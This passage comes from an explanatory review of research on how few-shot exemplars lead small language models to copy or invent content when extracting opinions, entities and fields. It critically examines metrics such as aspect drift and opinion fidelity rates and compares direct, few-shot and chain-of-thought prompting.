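Yang and colleagues then tested which part of the prompt caused the copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the copied answer was about eight times as probable as the right one. When they blocked the model's access to the final ending of the most similar example, the right answer became about 13 times as probable as the copied one. In Qwen3-8B, blocking that ending had much less effect than blocking the requested word ("many" in the example above). So the models that copy depend heavily on the most similar example, while the models that don't copy depend mainly on the requested word.

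Suppressing the copying did not by itself produce right answers. During further training of SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, Yang and colleagues penalized ten heads for giving weight to the nearest example's ending. The weight dropped to almost nothing, yet the model never wrote the correct form. A larger model of the same family did learn to do so when 3% of the training text was documents with definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Ali and colleagues did get gains from pruning, but their model, OPT-350M, could already convert letters to upper case when it had enough exemplars. Suppressing copying therefore helps mainly when the model already has the skill the task requires.

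All 17 models are open-weight and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. However, companies often use models of these sizes to process large numbers of reviews cheaply.

### When training encourages blind copying

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on prompts that contain examples, so that it gets better at using them. Their choice of examples affects how much the model copies. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on random examples with training on the examples most similar to each input. It covered translation, database queries and converting requests into structured commands.

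Models trained with random exemplars gained little from a closely related exemplar, while models trained with similar exemplars used related ones well but learned less of the task itself. To test for blind copying, Malu and colleagues shuffled the outputs so that none belonged to its input, then measured how closely the model's answer matched an output attached to an unrelated input. Models trained with similar exemplars matched such outputs more closely. The researchers call the increase mild and treat the shuffled prompts as a stress test, since such prompts don't occur in normal use. They argue that a model that sees only relevant exemplars in training has no reason to learn to tell them from irrelevant ones.

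Two of the sample outputs come from normal prompts with random exemplars, and they are the closest examples in this research to ungrounded extraction. One model, based on Qwen 2.5 7B, was given the sentence "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" to translate into Lithuanian. It returned the translation from the first exemplar, which says that each tablet contains 121.3 mg of lactose. A smaller Llama model was given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report. It returned an exemplar's Tamil sentence about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison, although the two English sentences had little in common beyond the word "Iraq".

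Both answers are fluent and in the right language, but neither has any support in the input. They show that a model can copy a whole sentence from an exemplar, whereas the classification studies only show it repeating a label. But Malu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. Both models had also been trained in a way that encourages copying. The remedy was to mix random and similar exemplars in training, including prompts in which only one exemplar is similar. With that training, the same base models attempted real translations of both sentences.

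### An illustration with the laptop review

The following invented prompt shows how an exemplar could have led to "Good quality for price". The instructions and the list of allowed aspects would come first, as before.

```
Review: Good quality for price. The sound is clear.
Records: [price, "Good quality for price", 1],
[sound, "The sound is clear", 1]

Review: A fair price, but the strap tore.
Records: [price, "A fair price", 1],
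[durability, "the strap tore", -1]

Review: Incredibly fast and lightweight. Battery life too short,
price a bit high.
Records:
```

Both exemplars are correct. Between them, however, they begin every answer with a price record and give every price record a score of 1.

The laptop reviewer mentions speed first, but "price" is a likely first word because it follows "Records: [" twice earlier in the prompt and the review does mention the price. A comma and a quotation mark come next. Earlier in the prompt, these characters are followed once by "Good" and once by "A", so an induction head would raise the probability of both. The review instead supports "price a bit high".

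Suppose the model gives "Good" a probability of 30%. If the software picks "Good", the next three words become very likely because they follow it in the prompt. If each has a probability of 95%, the probability of the full phrase is 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 26%, so nearly all the risk is in the first word. Software that always picks the most probable token would avoid the phrase as long as some word from the review had a probability above 30%, but if "Good" were the most probable, the software would make the same mistake on every run.

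The score would probably be 1, like the other price scores. The model could then return to the review and extract "incredibly fast" and the real complaint about the price. That would give the same three records that LLaMA 3.2-3B returned, in the same order.

The match suggests that the model copied the exemplar, but the illustration was built to produce that match. "Good quality for price" is also a stock phrase in online reviews, so a small model could have produced it from its training alone. A simple test would be to put an odd phrase in the exemplar, such as "a bargain for any lighthouse keeper", and run the prompt again. If lighthouse keepers turned up in the laptop's records, the exemplar would be the source.

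## What happens when the examples are wrong, unrepresentative or too many?

In the laptop illustration, the model could have copied from the exemplars even though both were correct. Random labels barely hurt GPT-J at classification in Lyu and colleagues' test, although wrong exemplars ought to do more damage than correct ones. An earlier, broader experiment had found much the same. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 exemplars in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the permitted list. Across 26 datasets, nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions.

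In the same paper, however, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong instead of random. When random English words replaced the permitted labels, models that had to produce the label lost 5 to 16 points. So the models relied on the exemplars for the set of possible answers, but made little use of which answer went with which input.

That distinction is much harder to draw in extraction. "Positive" is a possible answer for any review, whereas an opinion phrase is a possible answer only for a review that contains it. An exemplar wrongly labelled "positive" therefore still shows a label the model may need. An exemplar that pairs a toaster review with "sound great" shows an answer that could not be right for that input, which is closer to the random English words than to the random labels. On this reasoning, wrong exemplars should hurt extraction more than classification.

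### Corrupting the exemplars on purpose

*PICLe* (Mamooler, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) ran its experiments on five biomedical datasets in which the model has to list every chemical, gene or disease in a sentence. Each prompt had ten examples, chosen for their similarity to the new sentence. The main model was Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved similarly.

One of their sample sentences reports that a pretreatment changed neither the inhibition of GABA-T nor "the elevation of brain GABA levels produced by VIG". The correct answer is GABA, GABA, VIG. They corrupted either the answer or the sentence and compared the resulting F1 with that of a prompt without exemplars:

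| What they changed | Exemplar's sentence | Exemplar's answer | F1 against no exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | original | GABA, GABA, VIG | higher |
| Answer: random chemicals from the dataset | original | quinoxalines, W13, N-acetylcysteine | clearly lower |
| Answer: the whole answer to another sentence | original | AMG | clearly lower |
| Answer: random English words | original | unmeliorated, suddy, vista | clearly lower |
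| Answer: other words from the same sentence | original | brain, pretreatment, elevation | lower |
| Sentence: random words in place of chemicals | "brain suddy levels produced by vista" | GABA, GABA, VIG | higher |
| Sentence and answer: the same random words in both | "brain suddy levels produced by vista" | unmeliorated, suddy, vista | higher |

They also shuffled the word order in the last two versions, and the results stayed above those without exemplars.

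Mamooler and colleagues conclude that an exemplar's answer must keep some connection in meaning with its sentence. That fits most of the table, but such a connection is different from grounding. The answer "Brain, pretreatment, elevation" consists entirely of words from the sentence, yet it lowered F1. In the row where random words replaced the chemicals, the exemplar is ungrounded because its answer names three chemicals that the sentence no longer contains. F1 still stayed higher than without exemplars.

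One possible explanation is that the altered sentence contains no real chemical, so the answer omits none. "Brain suddy levels" still reads like a phrase about a substance, and GABA is a substance. In the "quinoxalines" version, GABA is in the sentence, but the exemplar's answer gives something else. Mamooler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Partly correct answers

Errors in real exemplars are usually partial, such as one item that an annotator missed or added. To test such errors, Mamooler and colleagues changed each correct name with a probability between 10% and 90%, deleting some, substituting others, and in some versions adding names from elsewhere in the dataset. As long as some correct names remained, F1 stayed above its level without exemplars and close to its level with fully correct ones.

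Missing names did more harm than extra ones. Removing one name from the examples lowered F1 to the level reached without examples, while it took at least two added names to do the same. The researchers suggest preferring examples with many names in their answers.

That advice is reasonable for raising F1 but doubtful for avoiding ungrounded content. The substituted and added names came from other sentences, so the exemplars included answers that their text didn't support. This part of the experiment also scored only test sentences that contained at least one name, although 35% to 49% of sentences in the training data contained none. Any name a model returns for a sentence without names is wrong, so the scoring left out the inputs that would most clearly show a tendency to add names.

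### What a change in F1 leaves open

As with the review benchmarks, a lower F1 need not mean more invention. Mamooler and colleagues counted a name as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, so "brain GABA" for "GABA" would be one wrong item and one missing item. Some errors that researchers call hallucinations are not inventions either. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023) attributes false positives to hallucination and boundary mismatches. Its example of hallucination is a model that labeled "die" as a person in a sentence containing "died 5th century AD". The model dropped a letter from a word in the text and mislabeled it, but did not add a fact.

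Mamooler and colleagues' own extraction method shows that F1 can be misleading here. They had Mistral label 1,000 sentences without exemplars, asked it to check its answers, and used the results as exemplars. These labels were poor, with an F1 of 45.8. The table below gives the averages over the five datasets, in percent, after a final check by the model in every case.

| Exemplars | Precision | Recall | F1 |
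|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 37.7 | 46.4 |
| Machine-labeled, most similar to the input | 72.5 | 32.8 | 42.7 |
| Machine-labeled, drawn from clusters of related sentences | 61.8 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Human-labeled, most similar out of 100 | 73.6 | 42.5 | 52.8 |

*Precision* is the share of returned names that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct names that the model found. The clustered exemplars have the best F1 and the worst precision: about 38% of the names were wrong, against 26% to 28% with similar exemplars. Someone who wanted the fewest false records would choose a different row from someone who followed F1. (The clustered method also pooled the answers to several prompts, which helps recall and probably costs precision.)

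Better exemplar labels seemed to improve precision, which falls when a model outputs false records. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rather than Mistral labeled the exemplars, the labels' F1 rose from 45.8 to 62.7. The precision of the final output rose from 61.8% to 65.2%, while its F1 hardly changed. Some of the gain in precision could come from more accurate boundaries rather than fewer invented records.

### When more exemplars make the output worse

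In *Product Information Extraction using ChatGPT* (2023), Brinkmann, Der and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 562 records built from Amazon product titles such as "Canon EOS 1000D SLR 10 MP EF-S 18-55". They prompted the model either for one named attribute, such as the resolution (a closed prompt), or for every attribute it could find (an open prompt).

| Exemplars | Closed: F1 | Open: F1 | Open: precision | Open: recall |
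|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 58.0 | 86.9 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 93.2 | 83.9 | 91.1 | 81.0 |
| 6 | 94.5 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 82.8 |

More exemplars kept improving results in closed extraction. In open extraction, the first exemplar produced a very large gain, but adding two more reversed part of it. Much of the first gain came from matching the answer key's attribute names. Without an exemplar, the model would return "Megapixels: 10" where the answer key had "Resolution". The share of returned values that were wrong rose from 4.3% with one exemplar to 8.9% with three.

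Brinkmann and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt is the cause, and say that this needs further experiments. The kind of exemplars may also be a cause, because it changed along with their number. In the sets of three and six, a third of the exemplars were titles that did not contain the value in question, and a single exemplar could not include that mixture.

*From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, September 2026) is a benchmark of small open-weight models extracting field names and values from scanned forms and receipts. Anvari first varied the number of examples in the prompt, using clean text from 47 forms. The main score, value F1, measures how many words of each correct value the model recovered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.552 with no examples, 0.543 with one, 0.541 with two and 0.560 with three. LLaMA 3-8B rose from 0.359 with none to 0.557 with one, and peaked at 0.587 with two.

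Anvari then kept the number of exemplars at three and changed only which ones she used. She ranked the training forms by complexity, using measures such as the number of fields and the length of the values, and drew five sets of each kind before running any model.

| Exemplar set | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three simple forms | 0.515 | 0.553 |
| Three forms of middling complexity | 0.579 | 0.583 |
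| Three complex forms | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| One of each | 0.544 | 0.582 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, all five sets of simple forms did worse than no exemplars. But the luck of which exemplars were picked mattered about as much as the strategy for picking them. Among the five middling sets, scores for the same model ranged from 0.537 to 0.618, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst strategies. A developer who gets good results with one set of three exemplars therefore can't conclude that few-shot prompting works in general.

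Anvari says that her scores don't measure how often a model hallucinates. They count only the fields in the answer key. A model could return every correct field along with ten invented ones and get full marks.

In her runs with Qwen2.5-7B, one set of complex forms was so long that the prompt exceeded the input limit, and the software cut off part of the target document in all 47 cases. She left this set out of the averages. A production system with the same fault would give the model whole exemplars but only part of the text it was supposed to extract from.

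### Exemplars with nothing to extract

In *GPT-NER*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 repeat each sentence from a news dataset with marks around any names of a given type. With only two or four exemplars, picking the most similar sentences gave lower scores than picking at random. They explain that a sentence without names tends to resemble other sentences without names, so the prompt contains no marked name and the model has no pattern to follow. After two exemplars without names, GPT-3 turned "Japan get lucky win" into "Japan [Organization Entity] get lucky win".

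With 32 exemplars, the order reversed. On the same 100 test sentences, random exemplars gave an F1 of 83.1, similar sentences 92.7, and sentences with similar names 95.3. With that many exemplars, at least some would almost always include a marked name.

The opposite imbalance, in which every exemplar has something to extract, also causes errors, because the prompt gives the model no sign that an input may have nothing. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the only exemplar marks Columbus as a city, and GPT-3 then marks "Hendrix" as a location in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17". They call this hallucination, but the word is in the sentence and only its label is wrong.

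### Quotations that are really in the source

Most of these experiments can't separate invented content from other errors. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, November 2026) gets closer, because it required the model to support its records with word-for-word quotations. The study used 300 accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board. SmolLM2, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters, had to list details such as events, hazards and human errors, and link causes to consequences.

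| Prompt | F1 for concepts | Quotations found word for word | Outputs in the fully correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 3.7% | no usable quotations | 9.7% |
| One exemplar | 30.8% | 51.8% | 53.3% |
| Four fixed exemplars | 31.5% | 54.0% | 42.7% |
| Four similar exemplars | 32.3% | 59.5% | 33.3% |

Nearly half the quotations this model produced did not match the accident narrative. Similar exemplars improved on fixed ones by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.9), so the improvement is probably real, but broken formats were also more common. Nanyonga and colleagues point out that the test may reject a fair paraphrase or accept a quotation that has nothing to do with the concept beside it. Some of the gain could also come from copying. Accident reports share stock phrases such as "on final approach", so a phrase copied from an exemplar about a similar accident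 could match the new narrative by chance.

SmolLM2 performed too poorly without exemplars to show whether exemplars help or hurt grounding, so the researchers also ran Qwen3-8B on 35 of the narratives, with its reasoning mode off. Without exemplars, 78.9% of its quotations were word for word, compared with 70.4% with one exemplar, 74.9% with four fixed exemplars and 75.5% with four similar ones. F1 for concepts rose from 46.3% without exemplars to 51.4% with one. This pattern would be expected if exemplars improve the choice of concepts but make quotations less faithful to the text. However, 35 narratives are few, the researchers took them in processing order instead of at random, and they give no confidence interval for this difference. The result is a reason to repeat the test on a larger scale.

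Adding exemplars also led SmolLM2 to produce many more incorrect causal links. With one exemplar, it produced 281 links, of which 26 were correct. With four fixed exemplars, it produced 743, of which 31 were correct.

When exemplars were unrepresentative, the model mainly left things out. The exemplar in the one-exemplar prompt had no human, technical or environmental factors, and SmolLM2 found none of the 212 human factors, none of the 154 technical factors and one of the 394 environmental factors in the answer key. It had done slightly better on all three with no exemplars, even though most of those outputs were unreadable. Four similar exemplars contained about two environmental factors on average, compared with one in the fixed set, and F1 for that category rose from 0.5% to 12.6%. For human factors, the exemplars' coverage fell from four to about two, and F1 fell from 16.0% to 5.4%.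 The scores rose and fell with coverage, but Nanyonga and colleagues don't claim that coverage caused the differences because they did not vary it separately.

### Five flaws and their repairs

These experiments suggest five ways in which an exemplar or set of exemplars can go wrong. The invented samples below use a headphone review that says "The sound is clear."

| Flaw | What it looks like | Repair | Tested? |
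|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported output | [price, "good value", 1] | Remove or correct the record | Yes, but only with general accuracy scores |
| Paraphrased span | [sound, "crisp audio", 1] | Copy the reviewer's words | Not as a change to exemplars |
| No empty case | Every sample review has at least one record | Add a review whose answer is an empty list | Yes, with a side effect |
| Narrow topic | Every sample record is about sound | Cover the other aspects as well | Partly |
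| Too close to the input | A sample review worded almost like the new one | Keep the topic, change the wording | In classification |

*Unsupported output* is the easiest flaw to find, since a simple program can check whether the phrases in each exemplar's answer appear in its source text. Mamooler and colleagues' corruption tests show that fully wrong answers are harmful, and their switch to better labels suggests that repairing partly wrong answers raises precision. Repairs should keep the supported records, because F1 fell quickly when names were missing.

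The evidence on examples with a *paraphrased span* is indirect. Brinkmann and colleagues deliberately rewrote the values in their examples, turning "Dual-Core" into "2" and "8 Gigabytes" into "8GB", because shops need comparable values. They also accepted such forms as correct and did not run a version with exact copies. Simmering and Huoviala's fine-tuned GPT-3.5 learned to copy after training on thousands of exact answers, but three or four in a prompt may have much less effect. Even exact examples would not remove every mismatch. *Take One Step at a Time to Know Incremental Utility of Demonstration* (2023) describes a model that kept correcting the odd spacing of its source, writing "do n't" for "don 't". Simple rules can fix most mismatches of that sort.

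Adding an *empty case* reduces invented extractions, but it also suppresses some correct ones. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (2022) started with one exemplar that contained disease names and one that did not, then added a second without any. GPT-3 became more likely to return nothing, but the increase was about as large for sentences that mentioned a disease as for sentences that did not. In review extraction, the same effect would remove real complaints along with invented ones.

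Telling the model how to decline may be more precise than adding an exemplar. *Take One Step at a Time* reports that allowing the output "Neutral" significantly reduced hallucinations in extracting sentiment phrases, but gives no figures. Brinkmann and colleagues tested closed prompts without exemplars. Precision was 88.0% when the prompt explained what to answer if the title did not contain the value, and 63.2% without that explanation. Recall was also higher with the explanation. The instruction is therefore a better-supported first step than the extra exemplar, though a developer can use both.

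Examples that cover a narrow topic mainly cause omissions, and widening the range mainly reduces them. Using machine-labeled examples, Mamooler and colleagues compared random sets with sets that took one sentence from each cluster. The more varied sets raised recall from 39.8% to 48.6% but lowered precision from 68.1% to 64.8%. Anvari's mixed sets, which varied in complexity instead of topic, had no consistent advantage. Varied examples are worth using for completeness, but there is little sign that they reduce ungrounded content.

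The last flaw, an exemplar too close to the input, is the hardest to assess. The copying effect is a good reason to avoid near-copies, and Lyu and colleagues improved classification by using the neighboring sentence instead. In extraction, however, similar exemplars have mostly helped. They raised F1 for Wang and colleagues and the share of real quotations for Nanyonga and colleagues. When the labels were machine-made, Mamooler and colleagues got a lower F1 from similar exemplars than from random ones (42.7 against 47.9), but the random condition pooled the answers to five prompts, and the similar exemplars had higher precision. For now it seems sensible to keep similar exemplars and check their records especially carefully, because a model is most likely to repeat a mistake when the exemplar containing it is a near-copy of the input.

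## What did a side-by-side test of direct, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts find?

Nie and Sun tested prompts with and without examples, and with and without written reasoning, on the same sets of reviews. Prompts with examples but no reasoning produced the largest share of aspects from outside the allowed list. Asking for reasoning reduced that share but often made the extracted opinions less similar to the review text. These results are more mixed than the paper's case study suggests.

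### How the system extracts opinions

The first stage of HADSF, their rating-prediction system, builds the list of allowed aspects from the reviews themselves:

1. It draws five random samples, each with 20% of the reviews.
2. LLaMA 3.3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, condenses each sample into a shorter text and lists the aspects in it.
3. Software turns each aspect into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups aspects with similar embeddings, such as "ambiance", "atmosphere" and "environment".
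4. Each group contributes one aspect to the list: the one most similar to the rest of the group, with frequent aspects counting for more.

Lists of 10 or 15 aspects led to the best rating predictions, and lists of 5 or 20 did noticeably worse. Lists this short have to cover every musical instrument or every restaurant in the data, so a customer can easily comment on something not listed.

In the second stage, LLaMA 3.1-8B reads the reviews in date order and returns triples. Its prompt contains the list of allowed aspects and the customer and product history. After each review, the system adds any new aspects that are on the list to that history. This keeps off-list aspects out of later prompts, but it doesn't remove ungrounded records with an allowed aspect. If the model invents an opinion about a guitar's price, "price" will be in the prompt for every later review of that guitar.

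The data were 402,326 Amazon reviews of musical instruments, about a million of industrial and scientific products, and about 1.5 million Yelp reviews of restaurants. Nie and Sun say they kept only Amazon customers and products with more than 25 records, but their counts work out to about 1.25 reviews per customer for musical instruments. Either one of these descriptions is wrong or the counts come from before the filtering. The discrepancy makes little difference to a comparison of prompts on the same reviews, but if the counts are right, most customers had no history for the system to use.

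### Two measures of hallucination

Nie and Sun measure hallucination with two scores. The *Aspect Drift Rate* (ADR) is the average share of extracted aspects that are not on the allowed list, so lower is better. The *Opinion Fidelity Rate* (OFR) is the average similarity between each extracted opinion and the closest passage of the review, so higher is better.

```
ADR = average over reviews of
      (records with an off-list aspect) / (all records)

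OFR = average over reviews of
      (sum of sim(o, r) over all records) / (all records)

sim(o, r) = 1, if opinion o appears word for word in review r
          = otherwise, the highest value of cos(o, p)
            over all passages p of r with L - 2 to L + 2 tokens
```

L is the number of tokens in the opinion. To compare an opinion with a passage, the program averages the embeddings of the tokens in each, which gives two lists of numbers u and v. It then computes their *cosine similarity*:

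```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)
```

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The program compares the opinion with every passage of about the same length, because a short opinion wouldn't closely match a long review as a whole, even if the reviewer had written nearly the same words.

Here is a small invented case, with performance, durability and price as the allowed aspects:

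```
Review A: Boils fast but the lid feels flimsy.
Records:  [performance, "Boils fast", 1],
          [design, "the lid feels weak", -1]

Review B: Cheap and quiet.
Records:  [price, "Cheap", 1]
```

In review A, "design" is not on the list, so half of the aspects have drifted, while in review B none have. ADR is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25. One record in three is off the list, but ADR is lower because each review counts equally, however many records it has.

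For OFR, "Boils fast" and "Cheap" each score 1 because they appear word for word. "The lid feels weak" has four words, so the program compares it with every passage of two to six words. The closest is "the lid feels flimsy". Suppose each word is one token, all embeddings have length 1, "weak" and "flimsy" have a similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs of different words have a similarity of 0. The cosine is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.90. Review A scores (1 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.95 and review B scores 1, so OFR is their mean, 0.975.

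The model left out "quiet" in review B, and neither score changed. Both scores cover only the records a model returns, so they can't detect omissions. They are also undefined for an empty list, because the formula divides zero by zero. A model that correctly returns nothing for a review without opinions therefore gets no credit unless the software adds a rule for that case.

OFR may also depend on review length, because a longer review has more passages that could closely match an opinion. A four-word opinion is compared with about 160 passages in a 35-word review, the average length for industrial products, and about 435 in a 90-word review, the average for Yelp. Eight of the ten models that Nie and Sun scored had their highest OFR on Yelp, though this might be because restaurant reviews are easier to quote. Comparing OFR between prompts on the same dataset is safer than comparing it between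 datasets.

### The four prompts

The test combined two choices, exemplars or none and written reasoning or none, to make four prompts. Nie and Sun ran each prompt with LLaMA 3.1-8B and LLaMA 3.3-70B on all three datasets, with the same list of allowed aspects throughout. They present the scores in a chart and describe the pattern in words:

| Prompt | Off-list aspects (ADR) | Similarity of opinions to the review (OFR) |
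|---|---|---|
| Direct | lower than few-shot | often higher than with reasoning |
| Few-shot | highest of the four | often low, especially for 8B on industrial products and 70B on Yelp |
| Reasoning, no exemplars | lowest of the four on 8B | often lower than without reasoning |
| Reasoning and exemplars | lowest of the four on 70B | still high on 70B |

Few-shot prompting without reasoning made the models stray from the list most, with the highest ADR on every dataset. This is surprising at first, because exemplars are supposed to show a model which labels to use. The exemplars may have contained aspects that were not on the list for that dataset. For instance, an exemplar about a restaurant's "service" could lead a model to use that label for a guitar shop. If that was the cause, a developer could correct the problem by rewriting those exemplars.

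Reasoning lowered ADR for both models, but adding exemplars to it had opposite effects. The 8B model stayed closest to the list when it reasoned without exemplars, and the 70B model when it reasoned with them. A larger model may be better at copying an exemplar's format while ignoring its content. With only two models, though, the difference could have other causes, such as the 70B model being a later release (LLaMA 3.3 rather than 3.1).

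A sample of written reasoning in the paper suggests how such reasoning could reduce drift. The model goes through a list of allowed aspects that includes "ease of use", "product quality" and "value for money", picks out phrases from the review, and matches each phrase to an aspect. Because it has just written the allowed aspects, it is more likely to use them in the records.

The same steps could explain the lower OFR. If the model rephrases an opinion while reasoning, it can later copy that wording instead of the reviewer's. Nie and Sun describe the drop as more "opinion-level speculation", meaning the model reads more into the review than is there. Speculation and fair paraphrase both lower the similarity, so OFR can't be used to tell them apart. The drop was most evident on musical instruments and industrial products. Having a person read a sample of the affected records would show which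 explanation is right.

The faults behind the two scores also differ in how easy they are to repair. A program that finds an off-list aspect can delete the record or ask the model for another label, but an invented opinion under a permitted label is much harder to find. In these results, reasoning helps most with off-list aspects, which a few lines of code can already catch, and may add invented opinions, which such code can't catch. Still, reasoning with exemplars seems to have been a good choice for the 70B model, because it had the lowest ADR and kept OFR high. Nie and Sun call it the most balanced combination.

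Choosing a prompt for another system based on this test would be risky. In Anvari's results on scanned forms, using a different set of three examples could change a score by 0.08 with the same model and strategy. If Nie and Sun used only one set of examples, their few-shot results partly reflect that set.

### The case study makes a stronger claim

An appendix to the paper shows three sample outputs and concludes that chain-of-thought prompting "effectively mitigates harmful hallucinations" compared with direct or few-shot prompting. The samples can't support this, because each comes from a different model and a different review:

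- The direct answer is LLaMA 3.1-8B's, for a review of a musical instrument.
- The chain-of-thought answer comes from a version of Llama 8B with extra training on reasoning, for a review of a guitar pedal.
- The answer with the invented opinion is LLaMA 3.2-3B's, for the laptop review.

The last of these models is less than half the size of the other two, and Nie and Sun found that smaller models had more trouble quoting. On musical instruments, LLaMA 3.2-3B had an OFR of 0.73, against 0.91 for LLaMA 3.1-8B. The invented opinion might have appeared with any prompt. Nie and Sun labeled no hallucinations in the direct answer, so the samples give no reason to prefer a reasoning prompt to a direct one.

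The exemplars to which the paper attributes "Good quality for price" may be in the code repository it links to, or in a dataset called "hadsf" on Nie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The dataset was last updated in December 2025. If one of the exemplars contained the phrase, the paper's explanation would be very convincing. Running the same model on the laptop review again without that exemplar would be an even better test.

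The controlled comparison is much better evidence than the samples, but it supports only half of the claim. Chain-of-thought prompting led to fewer aspects that were not on the list. However, "Good quality for price" is an invented opinion, and scores for opinions often got worse with chain-of-thought prompting.

### Scoring the laptop output

ADR has little to do with invented content, as the laptop output that Nie and Sun chose to illustrate hallucination shows. Its three records have the aspects price, performance and price. If both labels are on the allowed list, none of the records has drifted and ADR is 0 / 3 = 0, the best possible score.

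The list may not have contained "price". The guitar pedal review comes from the same dataset, and the allowed aspects in that sample include "value for money", which the grouping step would probably have merged with "price". If "price" was not on the list, two of the three aspects are off the list and ADR is 0.67. The score would then penalize the real complaint about the price as much as the invented praise. ADR does not separate the two whether or not "price" was on the list.

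The invented phrase, "Good quality for price", does lower OFR. The other two phrases, "Incredibly fast" and "and the price feels a bit high", are in the review, so each scores 1. If we keep the simplified assumptions from the kettle example but treat all different words as unrelated, the best match for the invented phrase is "price feels a bit high for". The two share two words, so their cosine is 2 / (√4 × √6), or about 0.41. OFR for the review is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.41) / 3 = 0.80. Real embeddings would probably give a higher figure, because words such as "good" and "high" are somewhat related.

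A score of 0.80 could also come from three fair paraphrases that score 0.80 each. Averaging over a whole dataset makes this difference even harder to see. Anyone looking for invented opinions should check the lowest individual similarities, which the program has to compute anyway, as well as the average.

### Why reversed opinions can score well

Neither ADR nor OFR depends on the sentiment field. The laptop output labels the complaint about the price 0, and a label of 1 would not have changed either score.

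An opinion phrase can also reverse the reviewer's meaning and still score well. If the model had written "the lid feels sturdy" for the kettle whose lid "feels flimsy", three of the four words would match. Words with opposite meanings tend to have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences, so "sturdy" could be as close to "flimsy" as "weak" is. With a similarity of 0.6, the false opinion scores 0.90, the same as the faithful paraphrase. Even if the similarity were 0, the false opinion would still score 3 / (√4 × √3), or about 0.87, against the shorter passage "the lid feels".

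Experiments with real embeddings confirm the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity although they contradict each other. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Nine embedding models gave the paraphrase similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation scores between 0.93 and 0.97, and none scored the paraphrase higher.

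One sentence about polar bears could be a fluke, so Cao repeated the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, the original sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. Among pairs rated above 0.8, this fell to 23%. Cao compared whole sentences, while OFR compares short phrases by averaging their tokens, so the exact rates will differ for OFR.

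The rule for exact matches adds to this problem. If a reviewer writes "not worth the price" and the model returns "worth the price", that exact phrase appears in the review, so the program skips the embeddings and gives the record a perfect score of 1. The fault that Šmíd and colleagues found most often, an opinion such as "mild" where the reviewer wrote "too mild", would also score 1. OFR is therefore best at finding opinions about subjects the reviewer never discussed, and weak at finding opinions that have the right subject but the wrong meaning.

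### Ordinary models and models trained to reason

Nie and Sun also scored ten models outside the prompt test. Two of these were smaller models that had learned to reason from text DeepSeek-R1 had written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the original with rewards for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then *distilled* it into smaller models in this way. Nie and Sun compared each distilled model with an ordinary one of the same family and size:

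| Dataset | Size | ADR, ordinary | ADR, distilled | OFR, ordinary | OFR, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 8B | 0.1153 | 0.0541 | 0.9121 | 0.8480 |
| Industrial products | 8B | 0.1606 | 0.0370 | 0.8770 | 0.8485 |
| Yelp restaurants | 8B | 0.0804 | 0.0192 | 0.9892 | 0.8743 |
| Musical instruments | 14B | 0.0322 | 0.0124 | 0.9153 | 0.9289 |
| Industrial products | 14B | 0.0263 | 0.0117 | 0.9361 | 0.9366 |
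| Yelp restaurants | 14B | 0.0398 | 0.0156 | 0.9555 | 0.9305 |

The distilled models kept closer to the allowed list in all six comparisons, and ADR fell by at least half each time. At 8B, however, the distilled model's opinions were less similar to the reviews on every dataset, with the largest drop on Yelp. At 14B, OFR was slightly higher on musical instruments, the same on industrial products and slightly lower on Yelp.

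The 8B results match the prompt test, in which reasoning also lowered ADR and often OFR. This makes the trade-off more credible, at least for small models. But the pairs in the table differ in more than reasoning. The ordinary models had further training to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek lists the versions without that training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, as the starting points for its distilled models. A model with less of this training might follow "copy the opinion from the review" less often, whether or not it reasons. The 8B and 14B pairs also come from different families, Llama and Qwen, so the better result at 14B can't be attributed to size alone.

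Across the ordinary models, size had a clearer effect on OFR than on ADR. On musical instruments, OFR rose from 0.73 to 0.91 to 0.99 as the LLaMA models grew from 3B to 8B to 70B, while ADR went from 0.10 to 0.12 to 0.07. A model can also do better than another on one score and worse on the other. On the same reviews, Qwen2.5-3B had a much lower ADR than Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.03 against 0.09), but also a much lower OFR (0.73 against 0.90). Combining the two scores into a single "hallucination rate" would hide this difference.

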